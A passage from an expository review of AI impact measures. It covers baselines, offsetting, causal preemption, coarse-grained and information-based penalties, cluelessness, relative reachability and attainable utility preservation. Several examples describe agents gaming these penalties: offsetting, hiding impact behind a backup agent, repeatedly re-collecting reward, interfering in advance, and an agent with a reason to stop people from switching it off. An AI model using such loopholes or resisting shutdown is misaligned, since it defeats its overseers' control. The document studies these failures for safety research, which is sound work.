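Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is fairly harmless. This is true of a cleaning robot, but a car will crash if the system driving it does nothing on a bend. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a stepwise penalty would therefore not discourage the system from spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would also spill in the crash. A measure that penalises every departure from the baseline would even penalise the system for steering round the bend.

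The never-acted baseline does better if the car was parked when the system took over, because the car would still be parked and the coffee still in its cup. But Lindner and colleagues note that the system may take over from a human driver while the car is moving, and then the comparison world also contains a crash. They consider this an open problem for every task that requires continuous control.

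One solution is to use a better default than the null action, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues expect such a default to be difficult to define without referring to the task. An expert could also write a safe default policy by hand, but Lindner and colleagues say this takes a long time and is not always feasible. Writing the policy by hand would also require some of the task-specific work that an impact measure is supposed to save.

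Krakovna and colleagues answered part of this criticism in advance in the 2020 paper. They say that a baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, which may be bad, and that its purpose is to leave out events the agent did not cause. This works well as an answer for the sushi but less well for the car, which is heading towards the bend only because the system drove it there.

The table sets the baselines against these cases. The last column assumes that the car was parked when the system took over.

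| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Rescued vase | Does a vase dropped from a tower count? | Open door | Does spilled coffee count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes it | Agent leaves it safe | Yes | Agent closes it | Yes |
| Agent never acted | Agent leaves it alone | Agent puts it back | Yes | Agent closes it | Yes |
| Stepwise, no simulation | Agent leaves it alone | Agent leaves it safe | No | Agent leaves it open | No |
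| Stepwise, with simulation | Agent leaves it alone | Agent leaves it safe | Yes | Agent leaves it open | No |

### Why some offsetting is wanted

The agent should not undo its rescue of the vase, but it should close the door it opened. Lindner and colleagues argue that offsetting is good when it undoes something that was only a means to the task, and bad when it undoes a consequence of completing the task. The never-acted baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

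Krakovna prefers to keep the never-acted baseline and have the reward function protect the result of the task. Instead of 50 points for the rescue, the designer could give the agent 3 points for every step on which the vase is off the belt and whole. With the 1-point penalty from before, leaving the vase safe earns 2 points a step for 18 steps, while putting it back earns that for only 3 steps. She thinks it is reasonable to leave this to the reward function, which is there to define what counts as completing the task. The one-off reward also had another problem. In her first version of the environment, the agent kept putting the vase back and taking it off again to collect more reward, until she changed the layout so that the agent could not catch up with the vase.

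Lindner and colleagues have three objections. If the reward for completing a task is large enough to prevent offsetting, it may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the harmful side effects of completing it. Some tasks have no moment of completion, because the agent earns rewards throughout. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

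AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised another difficulty. People want a cure for cancer because of what the survivors will do with their lives, and it seems very hard to write all of that into a reward function. Krakovna agreed and said she had no good answer. She mentioned resetting the baseline once the agent completes its task, so that the cure becomes part of the comparison world, but she found this "a bit hacky". It could also fail in a case they had discussed, in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant and pollutes a river. If the baseline resets when the plant is finished, the existing pollution becomes part of the comparison world too, and the agent has no reason to clean it up.

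Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing for the same period. A robot going out for groceries would then close the door behind it, but would have no reason to reverse what it did years ago. This limits the damage from bad offsetting but doesn't eliminate it, because the agent could still put a rescued vase back within the period. The comparison also misses any harm that appears after the period ends.

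Lindner and colleagues prefer to use a causal graph, a diagram that shows which events affect which others. The agent would leave the effects of reaching the goal alone and could offset everything else. This works for the vase and the door if someone has the graph and the task has a definite goal. It helps less with pollution from running the power plant. The electricity and the pollution both follow from having a working plant, so the rule would stop the agent from offsetting either. The graph doesn't show that people want the electricity but not the pollution.

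### What would have happened by chance

In these examples, the world could have gone only one way without the agent. Suppose instead that the person comes into the restaurant on 10% of days and eats the sushi when he does. Without the agent, an average of 0.9 of a dish remains. On a day when he comes, letting him eat leaves none, which is below the average, so the agent again has an incentive to take his food away.

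Krakovna therefore wants to compare the outcome with what would have happened on that particular day. If the person was going to come, the sushi is also gone in the baseline. In a simulation, the designer can do this by using the same random numbers for both worlds, but nobody can do that with a real restaurant. The 2020 paper's proof that its method avoids interference covers only environments without chance.

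Lindner and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, which is to compare the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over disturbances that do not come from the agent. In a chaotic environment, two particular courses of events soon differ in countless ways whatever the agent does. A measure that compares them therefore penalizes every action heavily, and the agent does nothing unless the penalty weight is so low that it also permits real side effects. In 2021, they knew of no impact measure that compared probabilities this way in practice.

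But averaging allows another kind of offsetting. Suppose the agent keeps the sushi from the person every time they come, and throws the dish out on one in nine of the other days. The dish is gone on 10% of days, just as it would be without the agent. A measure based only on this probability would assign no impact to a policy that never lets the person eat. To detect the difference, the measure would also have to include who ate the sushi.

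### When another agent would have done the same

The inaction baselines leave out whatever would have happened anyway, which is why they work for the sushi, but this can also hide the agent's own effects. Suppose two robots can each carry a box across a room by the short path, which goes through a vase. The second robot is a backup that sets off only if the first stands still. The first robot carries the box and breaks the vase. If it had taken the null action, the second would have broken the vase, so the vase is broken in the baseline and the first robot's measured impact is zero. The second robot stood still, so its impact is zero too. An agent that could build or hire its own backup might arrange this deliberately. The starting-state baseline avoids this problem because the vase was whole at the start.

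Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar gap on purpose. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people need two coordinates to aim a laser at it. One AI, Alice, calculates the first coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the second. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. The laser would miss in those worlds, so each AI can count its own output as low impact, and together they deflect the asteroid.

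Armstrong and Levinstein also list the harmful version as a known issue: several AIs that each have a low impact might have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, which they call a patch. If the first robot ignored its backup, the vase would be whole in the baseline and the robot would be penalized for breaking it. Extending this rule to people would be bad, because an agent that left the hungry person out of its baseline would again have a reason to take the sushi.

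Philosophers call the backup case preemption, meaning that one cause prevents another from producing the same result. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) illustrates it with an assassin who poisons a drink. If he hadn't, a backup assassin would have, and the victim would have died anyway. Courts often use the but-for test, under which an act causes an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. By this test, the first assassin did not cause the death. The first robot is cleared in the same way, because an inaction baseline is essentially a but-for test with the null action as the alternative.

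The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a better test. They describe a situation with a structural model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. In the version from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
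2. There is some set of other variables such that, if they keep their actual values, changing the event would have prevented the outcome.
3. No part of the event is superfluous.

If the set in the second condition is empty, this becomes the but-for test, as *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) notes.

For the robots, let A = 1 if the first robot takes the short path, B = 1 if the backup does, and V = 1 if the vase breaks. The equations are B = 1 − A and V = max(A, B). The actual values are A = 1, B = 0 and V = 1. Changing A to 0 makes B equal 1, so the vase still breaks and the first robot is not a but-for cause. Under Halpern's definition, we can hold B at its actual value of 0. Changing A to 0 then keeps the vase from breaking, so the first robot caused the breakage.

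The definition also avoids the sushi problem, as long as the agent's action is compared only with the null action. The person keeps eating, as he actually did, and the agent that stood still is not counted as a cause of the sushi disappearing. If other alternatives were allowed, standing still would count as a cause, because the agent could have taken the sushi off the belt. Someone therefore still has to choose the null action when using structural models.

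They also need the right variables. According to *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), whether one event is a cause of another can depend on the model. If the first robot's model leaves out B and treats the breakage as inevitable, there is nothing to hold fixed, and the robot again counts as having no effect. In another standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Halpern's definition identifies her throw as the cause only if the model includes whether each stone hits the bottle, not just who threw.

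A harder case is overdetermination, where both causes operate at once. If the two robots hit the vase at the same moment and either would have broken it, Halpern's 2015 definition counts their two actions together as a cause, but neither alone. A penalty on what each robot causes by itself would again be zero. The earlier version in *Graded Causation and Defaults* counts each action as a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists more recent work that defines a cause as a necessary part of some set of conditions that is enough for the outcome. This definition would probably count each robot's action as a cause, since each was enough to break the vase.

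Structural models can handle the backup case, but they are not a complete impact measure. They determine whether an act caused a specified outcome, such as the vase breaking, while an impact measure has to identify the outcomes and quantify them. Structural models also do not settle which effects an agent should undo, because the robot is the actual cause of both the rescued vase and the open door.

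## Impact as a difference between states of the world

Once the designers have chosen a baseline, they still need a way to measure how far the actual world is from it. The simplest rule, counting everything that is different, would give the same maximum score to lifting an arm and demolishing a building. Even when a robot only lifts its arm, the moving atoms pull very slightly on every particle that any effect could ever reach, and so change all their positions.

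If the baseline is a world in which nobody switched the robot on, even standing still gets the maximum penalty. In the two-vase room, the robot would subtract the same number from every plan's score, so it would take the short path through the vase, as it would without a penalty.

Yudkowsky worried that this failure might stay hidden at first. During training, an AI system may have a rough model of the world in which its actions affect only a few things. A penalty that counts those things then makes the system behave cautiously. If the system later learns enough physics to see that every action affects everything, the penalty stops influencing its choices. By then, it may be too intelligent for people to shut down.

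Adding up how far each particle moves is a little better, because a demolished building moves more matter than a lifted arm. But the weather is chaotic, so whatever the system does, the air molecules will eventually end up in completely different places. Yudkowsky pointed out that this measure would therefore give the system little reason to avoid steering a hurricane towards a particular city.

Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge of low impact. It hardly matters if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been, but it matters a great deal if an AI escapes and kills everyone. They propose several measures that might distinguish trivial differences from important ones.

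### Twenty billion questions

Their first proposal is to ignore most of the detail. The designers choose a very large number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds count as the same if all these variables have the same values in both. Sorting possible worlds into cells this way is called coarse-graining.

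Let V_w be the list of values that the variables have in world w, and let X again be the event that the signal to start the AI gets through. The penalty is

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The AI estimates the probability of each cell if the AI is on and if it is off, and R is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any cell. The cells are necessary because a complete description of a world includes whether the AI is on, so every such world has a probability of zero either given X or given ¬X. A cell can contain both worlds where the AI is on and worlds where it is off.

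Variables such as the rotation of Io, which few people care about, are included because an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI already in control could set every variable to any value, so the penalty has to stop it before it gains control. They suggest using millions or even billions of variables. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they expect each new variable to make it harder for the AI to find a harmful plan that satisfies the constraints on all of them.

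Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only needs its best estimate of R. The definitions can also be crude. For example, the Shanghai closing prices could be defined as the signal on a particular wire, even though that wire would carry noise or nothing in a world without a stock exchange. But the designers have to leave out anything too closely connected with whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use, which would change however well it behaved. Its effect on the whole county's electricity use, however, might be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

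### A breakfast that decides an election

Using probabilities is also meant to deal with chaos. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins as a result. They think this should still count as low impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election.

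Suppose the only variable is who wins, and the AI estimates that serving apricots raises Alice's chance from 0.500 to 0.501. Then R is 0.001, even if the breakfast turns out to decide the election, because the formula uses only what the AI could predict beforehand. If the AI instead runs a campaign that raises Alice's chance to 0.9, R is 0.4.

The same breakfast would score much higher if the AI knew that the other votes were tied and that apricots usually put this voter in the mood for Alice. Serving apricots might then raise Alice's chance of winning to 0.9 and score 0.4, the same as the campaign. This seems right, since the AI would be choosing the winner. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that the AI's limited ability to predict chaotic events helps to separate its accidental effects from its deliberate ones.

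The AI also can't avoid the penalty by splitting a campaign across hundreds of breakfasts. R compares the world with the AI on to the world with it off, so it measures the combined effect of everything the AI does. If the breakfasts together raise Alice's chance to 0.9, R is 0.4.

### Why the largest gap is a poor measure

The formula works for one variable but was designed for billions. The following calculation, which is not from Armstrong and Levinstein, shows what goes wrong with only twenty variables.

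Suppose each of the twenty variables can be 0 or 1, which gives 2^20 cells, or about a million. The first variable is 0 if Bob wins and 1 if Alice wins. Without the AI, Bob is certain to win, and the other nineteen variables are like coin tosses. Each of the 2^19 cells in which Bob wins therefore has a probability of 2^−19, or about 0.000002. Now suppose the AI makes Alice certain to win and changes nothing else. The probability moves to the 2^19 cells in which she wins, and each of these also gets about 0.000002.

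R is about 0.000002, because no cell has changed by more than that. The AI has completely reversed the election, yet its score is 500 times lower than its score for serving apricots when there was only one variable. Each extra coin-toss variable halves R again, so the variables that were supposed to constrain the AI weaken the penalty. R would be close to 1 if the AI forced all twenty variables to particular values, but it does not detect an AI that fixes a single important one.

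Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the formula could also work. One natural alternative is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps across all cells and ranges from 0 to 1. In the twenty-variable case, there are 2^20 gaps of 2^−19 each, so they add up to 2 and the distance is 1, the maximum.

Total variation has the opposite fault, because a faint change in everything scores nearly as high as a complete change. Suppose there are a billion independent variables, each with a 0.5 chance of being 1, and the AI raises each chance to 0.5001. Nobody looking at any one variable would notice the change. But the total number of 1s is almost certain to be higher than before, and the total variation distance is about 0.998, where the maximum is 1.

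The designers could instead compare the variables one at a time and take the largest gap. This gives 1 for the reversed election and only 0.0001 for the faint change, but it misses changes in how the variables depend on each other. Suppose exactly one of a hospital's two generators works each day, and each works half the time. The AI changes this so that on half of all days both work, and on the other half both fail. Each generator still works half the time, so this measure gives 0, even though the hospital now has no power on the days when both fail.

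| Case | Largest gap in any cell | Total variation | Largest gap in any one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast, one variable | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Campaign, one variable | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reversed election, twenty variables | 0.000002 | 1 | 1 |
| Faint change, a billion variables | almost 0 | 0.998 | 0.0001 |
| Two generators | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Naiff and Goel restate the proposal in terms of the variables' values instead of the probabilities of cells. Their penalty is the expected value of the largest difference between any variable's value in the actual state and its value in the baseline state. This would always penalise the reversed election, but in the same example it would also penalise an AI that did nothing. The nineteen coin tosses in the actual state are separate from the nineteen in the baseline, and at least one pair would differ with a probability of about 0.999998,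 so the penalty would be close to its maximum whatever the AI did. Using the same tosses in both states would avoid this, but again only in a simulation.

Naiff and Goel also describe a penalty, proposed by Charlie Griffin and colleagues, that penalizes the agent at each step for moving further from the baseline and offsets this when it moves back. If d_t is the distance at step t, the penalty for that step is γd_{t+1} − d_t. When the penalties are summed, with later ones counting for less, everything cancels except the distance at the end. A robot that opens a door and closes it again therefore receives no overall penalty. The same is true of a robot that blocks a fire exit for an hour and clears it before finishing, even though people were in danger for that hour.

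### How much it matters that the AI is on

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measuring impact by how useful it would be to know whether the AI was on. In an earlier forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong compared a powerful AI to the chess computer Deep Blue. He knew little about how a game against it would go, but he knew that he would lose. Similarly, if an AI's goal is to fill the universe with little smiley faces, that goal is the most important fact about the future, and it no longer matters who becomes the next president. Knowing that someone switched on a low-impact AI should be no more informative than knowing many other facts.

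To measure this, the designers choose a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, which are rules that score possible futures, and a large set ℱ of facts that could be true whether or not the AI is on. The penalty is

R = max_{u′ ∈ 𝒰, S ⊂ ℱ} |E(u′ | S ∪ X) − E(u′ | S ∪ ¬X)|

E stands for the expected score and S for some selection of the facts. R is the largest difference between any expected score with the AI on and the same score with it off, given any S. Suppose one utility function gives 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. With S empty, its expected score changes by 0.001 for the breakfast, 0.4 for the campaign and 1 for the reversed election, so R is at least that large in each case, however many other variables there are.

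Armstrong and Levinstein use many utility functions because nobody knows how to write down the right one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* gives a similar reason for a later method: an action with large effects on many different goals probably has a large effect on the true goal too. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having an AI select functions that probably include whatever people care about, then adding various others in case it has missed something. They exclude functions that depend directly on whether the AI is on.

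How well R measures impact therefore depends mostly on the choice of 𝒰. If 𝒰 contained every function of the cells with scores from 0 to 1, and S were empty, R would equal the total variation distance and have the same fault. If 𝒰 contained only a few functions, the AI could do great harm that none of them measured. The functions also need a common scale, because multiplying one of them by 1,000 multiplies its contribution to R by 1,000.

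Taking the maximum over S causes a separate problem. Suppose ℱ includes the facts that the other votes are tied and that this voter will choose Alice if and only if he gets apricots. The AI doesn't know either fact when it makes breakfast. Given both facts, Alice is certain to win if the AI is on and Bob is certain to win if it is off, so R is 1. The breakfast would therefore count as a huge impact after all, unless the designers excluded such facts from ℱ or averaged over S instead of taking the maximum.

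Armstrong nevertheless thought this kind of approach was promising. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, he picked "The information in the evidence" as the best of his early proposals and tried to work out an admittedly unrealistic example to see whether the proposal was solid enough to build on.

### Whether anyone could detect the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider defining an impact as low if it is impossible to detect. For example, if historians have a partial description of a nineteenth-century Londoner but no record that lets them tell whether this person ever existed, the person probably had very little impact.

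For an AI, they imagine an ideal estimator P with unlimited reasoning ability that can examine everything in the world at some later time, perhaps fifty years on. The real AI can't calculate P, so it uses its own limited estimator, P′, to guess what P would conclude. Ideally, P would find every piece of evidence g equally likely whether or not the AI had been on:

E′(|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|) = 0

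Here b is what people knew beforehand, and E′ is the AI's own expectation. However, an estimator that could see everything might always find some trace of the AI. So Armstrong and Levinstein give P a random sample of the evidence instead, and ask how large a proportion ρ it needs. R is the smallest ρ for which

E′(P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b)) > 10

or for which the same is true with the fraction turned upside down. An AI that has rebuilt the world will have left traces everywhere, so a tiny sample is enough to reveal it. This means that a high R goes with a low impact, and a designer would have to reverse the scale, for example by using 1 − R, before subtracting it from the score for the task.

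The designers say the threshold of 10 is arbitrary, but their use of an average ratio may matter more. Suppose the AI leaves a single trace, a log entry that is a million times more likely to exist if it was on. A sample of nine records in every million has only a 0.000009 chance of including that entry, but the ratio is a million when it does, which raises the average to about 10. An AI that left one harmless log entry would then seem extremely easy to detect. If the designers averaged the logarithm of the ratio instead, P would need about a sixth of all the records, which is closer to what people mean by hard to detect.

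Even with a better average, this measures how obvious an AI's traces are, not how much they matter. If a scientist publishes an AI's proof of a minor theorem under the AI's name, the AI will be easy to detect for as long as libraries exist. An AI that slowly poisoned a village's well would do more harm but might leave fewer records.

### Comparing the two futures as a whole

All these measures require someone to choose variables, utility functions or kinds of evidence. Armstrong and Levinstein's last suggestion tries to avoid this by comparing only the general shape of the two probability distributions. Without a powerful AI, the future could probably go in many ways. An AI pushing hard towards one goal would make a few of them much more likely, so the distribution would have a tall peak. A measure could compare the two distributions' peaks, averages or spread.

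Averages and spread still depend on how one measures the distance between possible worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein hope to use descriptions that stay similar under many natural distance measures. They also warn that these descriptions omit so much detail that an AI might completely rebuild the world for its own goal and still produce a distribution with the right shape.

The standard way to compare two distributions P and Q is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

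D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_w P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w))

The divergence between two distributions P and Q is 0 if they are the same, and grows as outcomes that are likely under P become less likely under Q. Let P be the distribution with the AI off and Q the distribution with it on. The AI is off in every world that is possible under P, so all of these worlds have a probability of 0 under Q. The formula then divides by 0, and the divergence is infinite whether the AI makes one paper clip or takes over the planet. Everything therefore gets the maximum score, which was the original problem.

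Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that a bounded Bregman divergence might work, but leave this open. These divergences form a large family. One of the simplest members adds up the squares of the differences in probability, and it is easy to try on a small case. Suppose four worlds are equally likely with the AI off. Each contributes (1/4)², for a total of 0.25. No world with the AI on can be one of these four, so its possible worlds simply add their own squares:

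- If four worlds are equally likely with the AI on, the divergence is 0.5.
- If the AI makes one world certain, it is 1.25.
- If the AI makes a hundred worlds equally likely, it is 0.26.

This measure penalises an AI for forcing the future into one outcome, as intended, but it would also reward an AI for making the future more random. An AI that replaced four peaceful futures with an equal chance of a hundred different disasters would receive a lower penalty than one that left the future as open as before.

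### Whether it is fair to ignore unforeseeable effects

Most of these measures deal with chaos by counting only the effects that the AI can foresee. This rule is convenient but could still be a bad one. Moral philosophers have a similar problem, because the unforeseen effects of an ordinary good deed may be far larger than its intended benefit.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves uses the example of helping an old lady across the road. Like the lifted finger in Naiff and Goel's example, helping her slightly delays other people and so changes which children some of them conceive. Everything those children do is then partly an effect of helping the old lady.

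Greaves rejects two easy solutions, that effects fade with time and that the good and bad effects cancel out. Fading is implausible because the number of people affected grows from one generation to the next. We also shouldn't expect the effects to cancel out. If each effect is like a step to the left or right with equal probability, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. After a million steps, it is around a thousand steps.

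She argues that unforeseeable effects can be ignored for a different reason. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but so might not helping her. For every way that helping could lead to this, there is an equally plausible way that not helping could, so a reasonable person should give both the same probability. The actual effects may be enormous, but they don't change the expected value of helping.

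The same reasoning supports leaving chaotic effects out of an impact measure. If a hurricane in Bangladesh next year is equally likely whether or not the AI moves its arm, then P(hurricane | X) = P(hurricane | ¬X) and the hurricane adds nothing to R. If the AI finds a way to steer a hurricane, the two probabilities differ and the hurricane counts toward R, so the AI is not free to cause hurricanes on purpose.

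Greaves's argument depends on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probabilities when there is no more reason to expect one than another. Stated that simply, the principle leads to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know nothing about the covers, the chance of a red one could be 1/2, because it is either red or not, or 1/n, because there are n colours. She thinks a restricted version is sound where the possibilities mirror each other, as with the old lady. An impact measure can have the same problem as the book example if the AI knows nothing about some variables and treats all its cells as equally likely, because its estimates then depend on how the designers happened to divide up the worlds.

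Yudkowsky had a more practical worry about ignoring unforeseeable effects. He asked whether an AI could acceptably release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Greaves's definition of "foreseeable" gives a good answer, because it includes any effect that someone has clear reason to consider more likely after one action than after another, even if it remains very unlikely. Under this definition, an AI that knows the poison will kill somebody has foreseen a death, even if it doesn't know who will die.

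It is harder to make an actual measure register that death. Suppose a million people live in a region and about 10,000 of them die each year, usually give or take 100 or so. An AI releases a poison that will kill about ten more people. The size of this effect depends on the variables:

- If there is a variable for each person's survival, the largest gap is only 0.00001.
- If the only variable is the total number of deaths, the total variation distance is about 0.04, a tenth of the score for the election campaign, because ten deaths hardly show among the usual variation.
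- If there is a variable for whether anyone dies of this particular poison, the gap is almost 1.

The last variable works, but a designer would think to include it only after thinking of the poison. The purpose of using billions of unrelated variables was that designers wouldn't have to anticipate specific dangers like this one.

An AI may also fail to foresee an effect because it has not looked for it. If a painting robot never tests its paint for poisonous fumes, it can't predict that they will harm anyone, and its estimate of R stays low. The designers could base R on what a better-informed observer would predict, such as the ideal estimator from the undetectability measure. But a sufficiently well-informed observer could also predict how the apricots would affect the election. The designers have to choose a level of knowledge at which R includes the harm from the fumes but not the effect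 of the apricots.

Greaves also describes cases of complex cluelessness, in which indifference doesn't help. There are reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one action will be systematically better than those of another and reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children makes the population larger at first, and lower child mortality also affects how many children people have, in ways that are difficult to estimate. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad.

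An impact measure avoids the last question because it measures only the size of the change. But it still needs a probability for each possible population. Greaves suggests that in such cases a reasonable person may have to consider a set of probability functions instead of settling on one. Each function would give a different R. A cautious designer could use the highest R, but then a few pessimistic guesses about the distant future might stop the AI from handing out bednets.

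*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, an impact measure can't rely on her argument to dismiss the distant effects of an ordinary action.

### Predictable effects that nobody minds

An effect can also be large and easy to predict without mattering to anyone. Naiff and Goel consider a measure based on large objects such as animals, mountains, planets and galaxies, which would ignore atoms, but reject it because of an example from Armstrong. In the example, an AI's work slightly unbalances the Earth, which will noticeably change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. The AI can estimate these changes, so a measure that leaves out unforeseeable effects would still count them.

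Suppose the measure multiplies the mass of each object by the distance it moves. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, and its people have a combined mass of roughly 4 × 10^11 kilograms. Shifting the Earth by one metre would count for more than a million times as much as moving every person 10,000 kilometres. Killing everyone would hardly affect the total, and if it allowed the AI to put the planets back on course, it would lower the measured impact.

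## Impact as a change in what can be achieved

Moving the Earth by one metre would leave everyone able to do whatever they could do before, while killing everyone would leave nobody able to do anything. A measure based on what people or agents can still do therefore correctly ranks the killing as the larger impact. The best-known impact measures work this way, but they differ on whether to count gains in ability as well as losses. Most of them measure what the agent can do rather than what people can do.

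### Getting back to the baseline

The simplest version measures how hard it is for the agent to return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

N is the number of steps that the policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a number up to 1 that makes distant states count as harder to reach. If γ_r is 0.9 and the best policy takes two steps, R is 0.81. If no policy can reach y, R is 0. If γ_r is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y under any policy. Plain unreachability is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline.

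In the two-vase room, suppose the robot is on either the near or far side, and each vase is either whole or broken. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The robot can cross the room in both directions and break either vase, but a broken vase stays broken. Let γ_r be 1, and let the baseline be the state with the robot on the near side and both vases whole.

Crossing the room scores 0, because the robot can walk back. Breaking one vase scores 1, because the robot can never restore the baseline. Breaking both also scores 1, so the measure distinguishes moving from breaking but doesn't reflect the amount of damage.

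Krakovna and colleagues show the same fault in a grid world where a box blocks the agent's way. On the quickest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner and cannot get it out. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box sideways and can push it back later. But the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so even this push makes the exact starting state unreachable. Both paths score 1, so the agent has no reason to take the longer one.

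### Counting the states that the agent loses

Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For each state x, the formula compares how reachable x is from the baseline with how reachable it is from the actual state. It counts only losses in reachability and averages them over all |S| states.

| What the robot has done | States it can still reach | Plain unreachability | Relative reachability |
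|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the room | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken one vase | 4 | 1 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| Broken both vases | 2 | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

Under this measure, a robot that has broken one vase still has a reason to spare the other. In the grid world with the box, pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so the agent prefers to push it sideways.

If γ_r is below 1, reversible changes are penalized too. Suppose it is 0.9, and the robot needs one step to cross the room and one step to break either vase from either side. The penalty is then about 0.045 for crossing and about 0.45 for breaking a vase. This tenfold difference seems reasonable for a robot that has to move to do its job.

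But breaking the first vase adds more to the penalty than breaking the second, and this gets worse in a room with more vases. Each broken vase halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2^k. In a room with a hundred vases, the first adds 0.5 and the tenth adds about 0.001. The penalty gives a robot that has already broken ten vases very little reason to avoid breaking the other ninety. With plain unreachability, this problem starts at the second vase, and relative reachability mostly postpones it.

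The scores also depend on how the designer describes the room. Suppose the second vase can stand in any of three places on the windowsill, and the designer includes the place in the description. The room then has 16 states, and breaking the second vase loses 12 of them, for a score of 0.75, while breaking the first still scores 0.5. Breaking the second vase scores higher only because the description includes more ways for it to be intact, not because anyone decided it was more valuable. Turner criticised relative reachability for needing a sensible description of the world's states before it can give sensible scores.

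### Tasks the agent might get next

Both formulas so far are reasonable guesses about what to count. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues instead tried to derive a measure from one reason side effects matter. People may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, and an agent that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it.

They treat the current task as the first of two. The second is unknown, and it consists of reaching some goal state. While doing the current task, the agent receives an extra reward for being well placed to do the next one:

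r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ_i F(i) V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i. V_i(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from state s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, because γ is interpreted as the probability that the current task continues for another step. β is the highest weight that still lets the agent finish its current task.

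If all eight states of the two-vase room are equally likely goals, and the number of steps doesn't matter, the sum is 1 with both vases whole, 0.5 with one broken and 0.25 with both broken. Each value is 1 minus the corresponding relative reachability score. Rewarding only reversibility amounts to assuming that the next task will always be to return to the starting state.

On its own, this reward encourages interference, as with the sushi on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a second, imaginary agent that starts the next task from the baseline state s′. Whichever agent reaches the goal first waits for the other, and the real agent gets credit only when both have arrived:

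V_i(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′))]

If nothing happens by chance, this is the smaller of the two agents' separate values, and the reward gives the real agent exactly the same incentives as relative reachability. For example, if the person would have eaten the sushi in the baseline, the imaginary agent never completes any task that involves it, so the real agent gains nothing by taking it.

The equivalence fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the next task will need a tool from a cupboard, and with probability 1/2 somebody will lock the cupboard before the agent reaches it. The formula treats the locking as independent for the two agents, so if the real agent does nothing, both succeed with probability 1/4. If it takes the tool out in advance, it always succeeds, and both succeed with probability 1/2. The agent therefore has an incentive to interfere with the cupboard before anyone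 has given it the next task.

### How well other goals could still go

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from a different problem, that the designers may have written the wrong reward function. The designers can watch the agent, notice the mistake and correct it. But the correction is no use if, for example, a factory robot has already wrecked the equipment it needs for the right goal.

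Attainable utility preservation (AUP) relies on the fact that abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase or decrease together. Someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, and a factory robot that spills paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. So an agent that stays able to pursue various auxiliary goals will probably stay able to pursue the correct goal, even if that goal isn't among them.

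Let Q_i(s, a) be the best total score that the agent could get on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did nothing but pursue that goal. Let ∅ be the null action. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the ordinary reward function and λ is the penalty weight. The agent works out how well it could do at the auxiliary goals but never pursues them.

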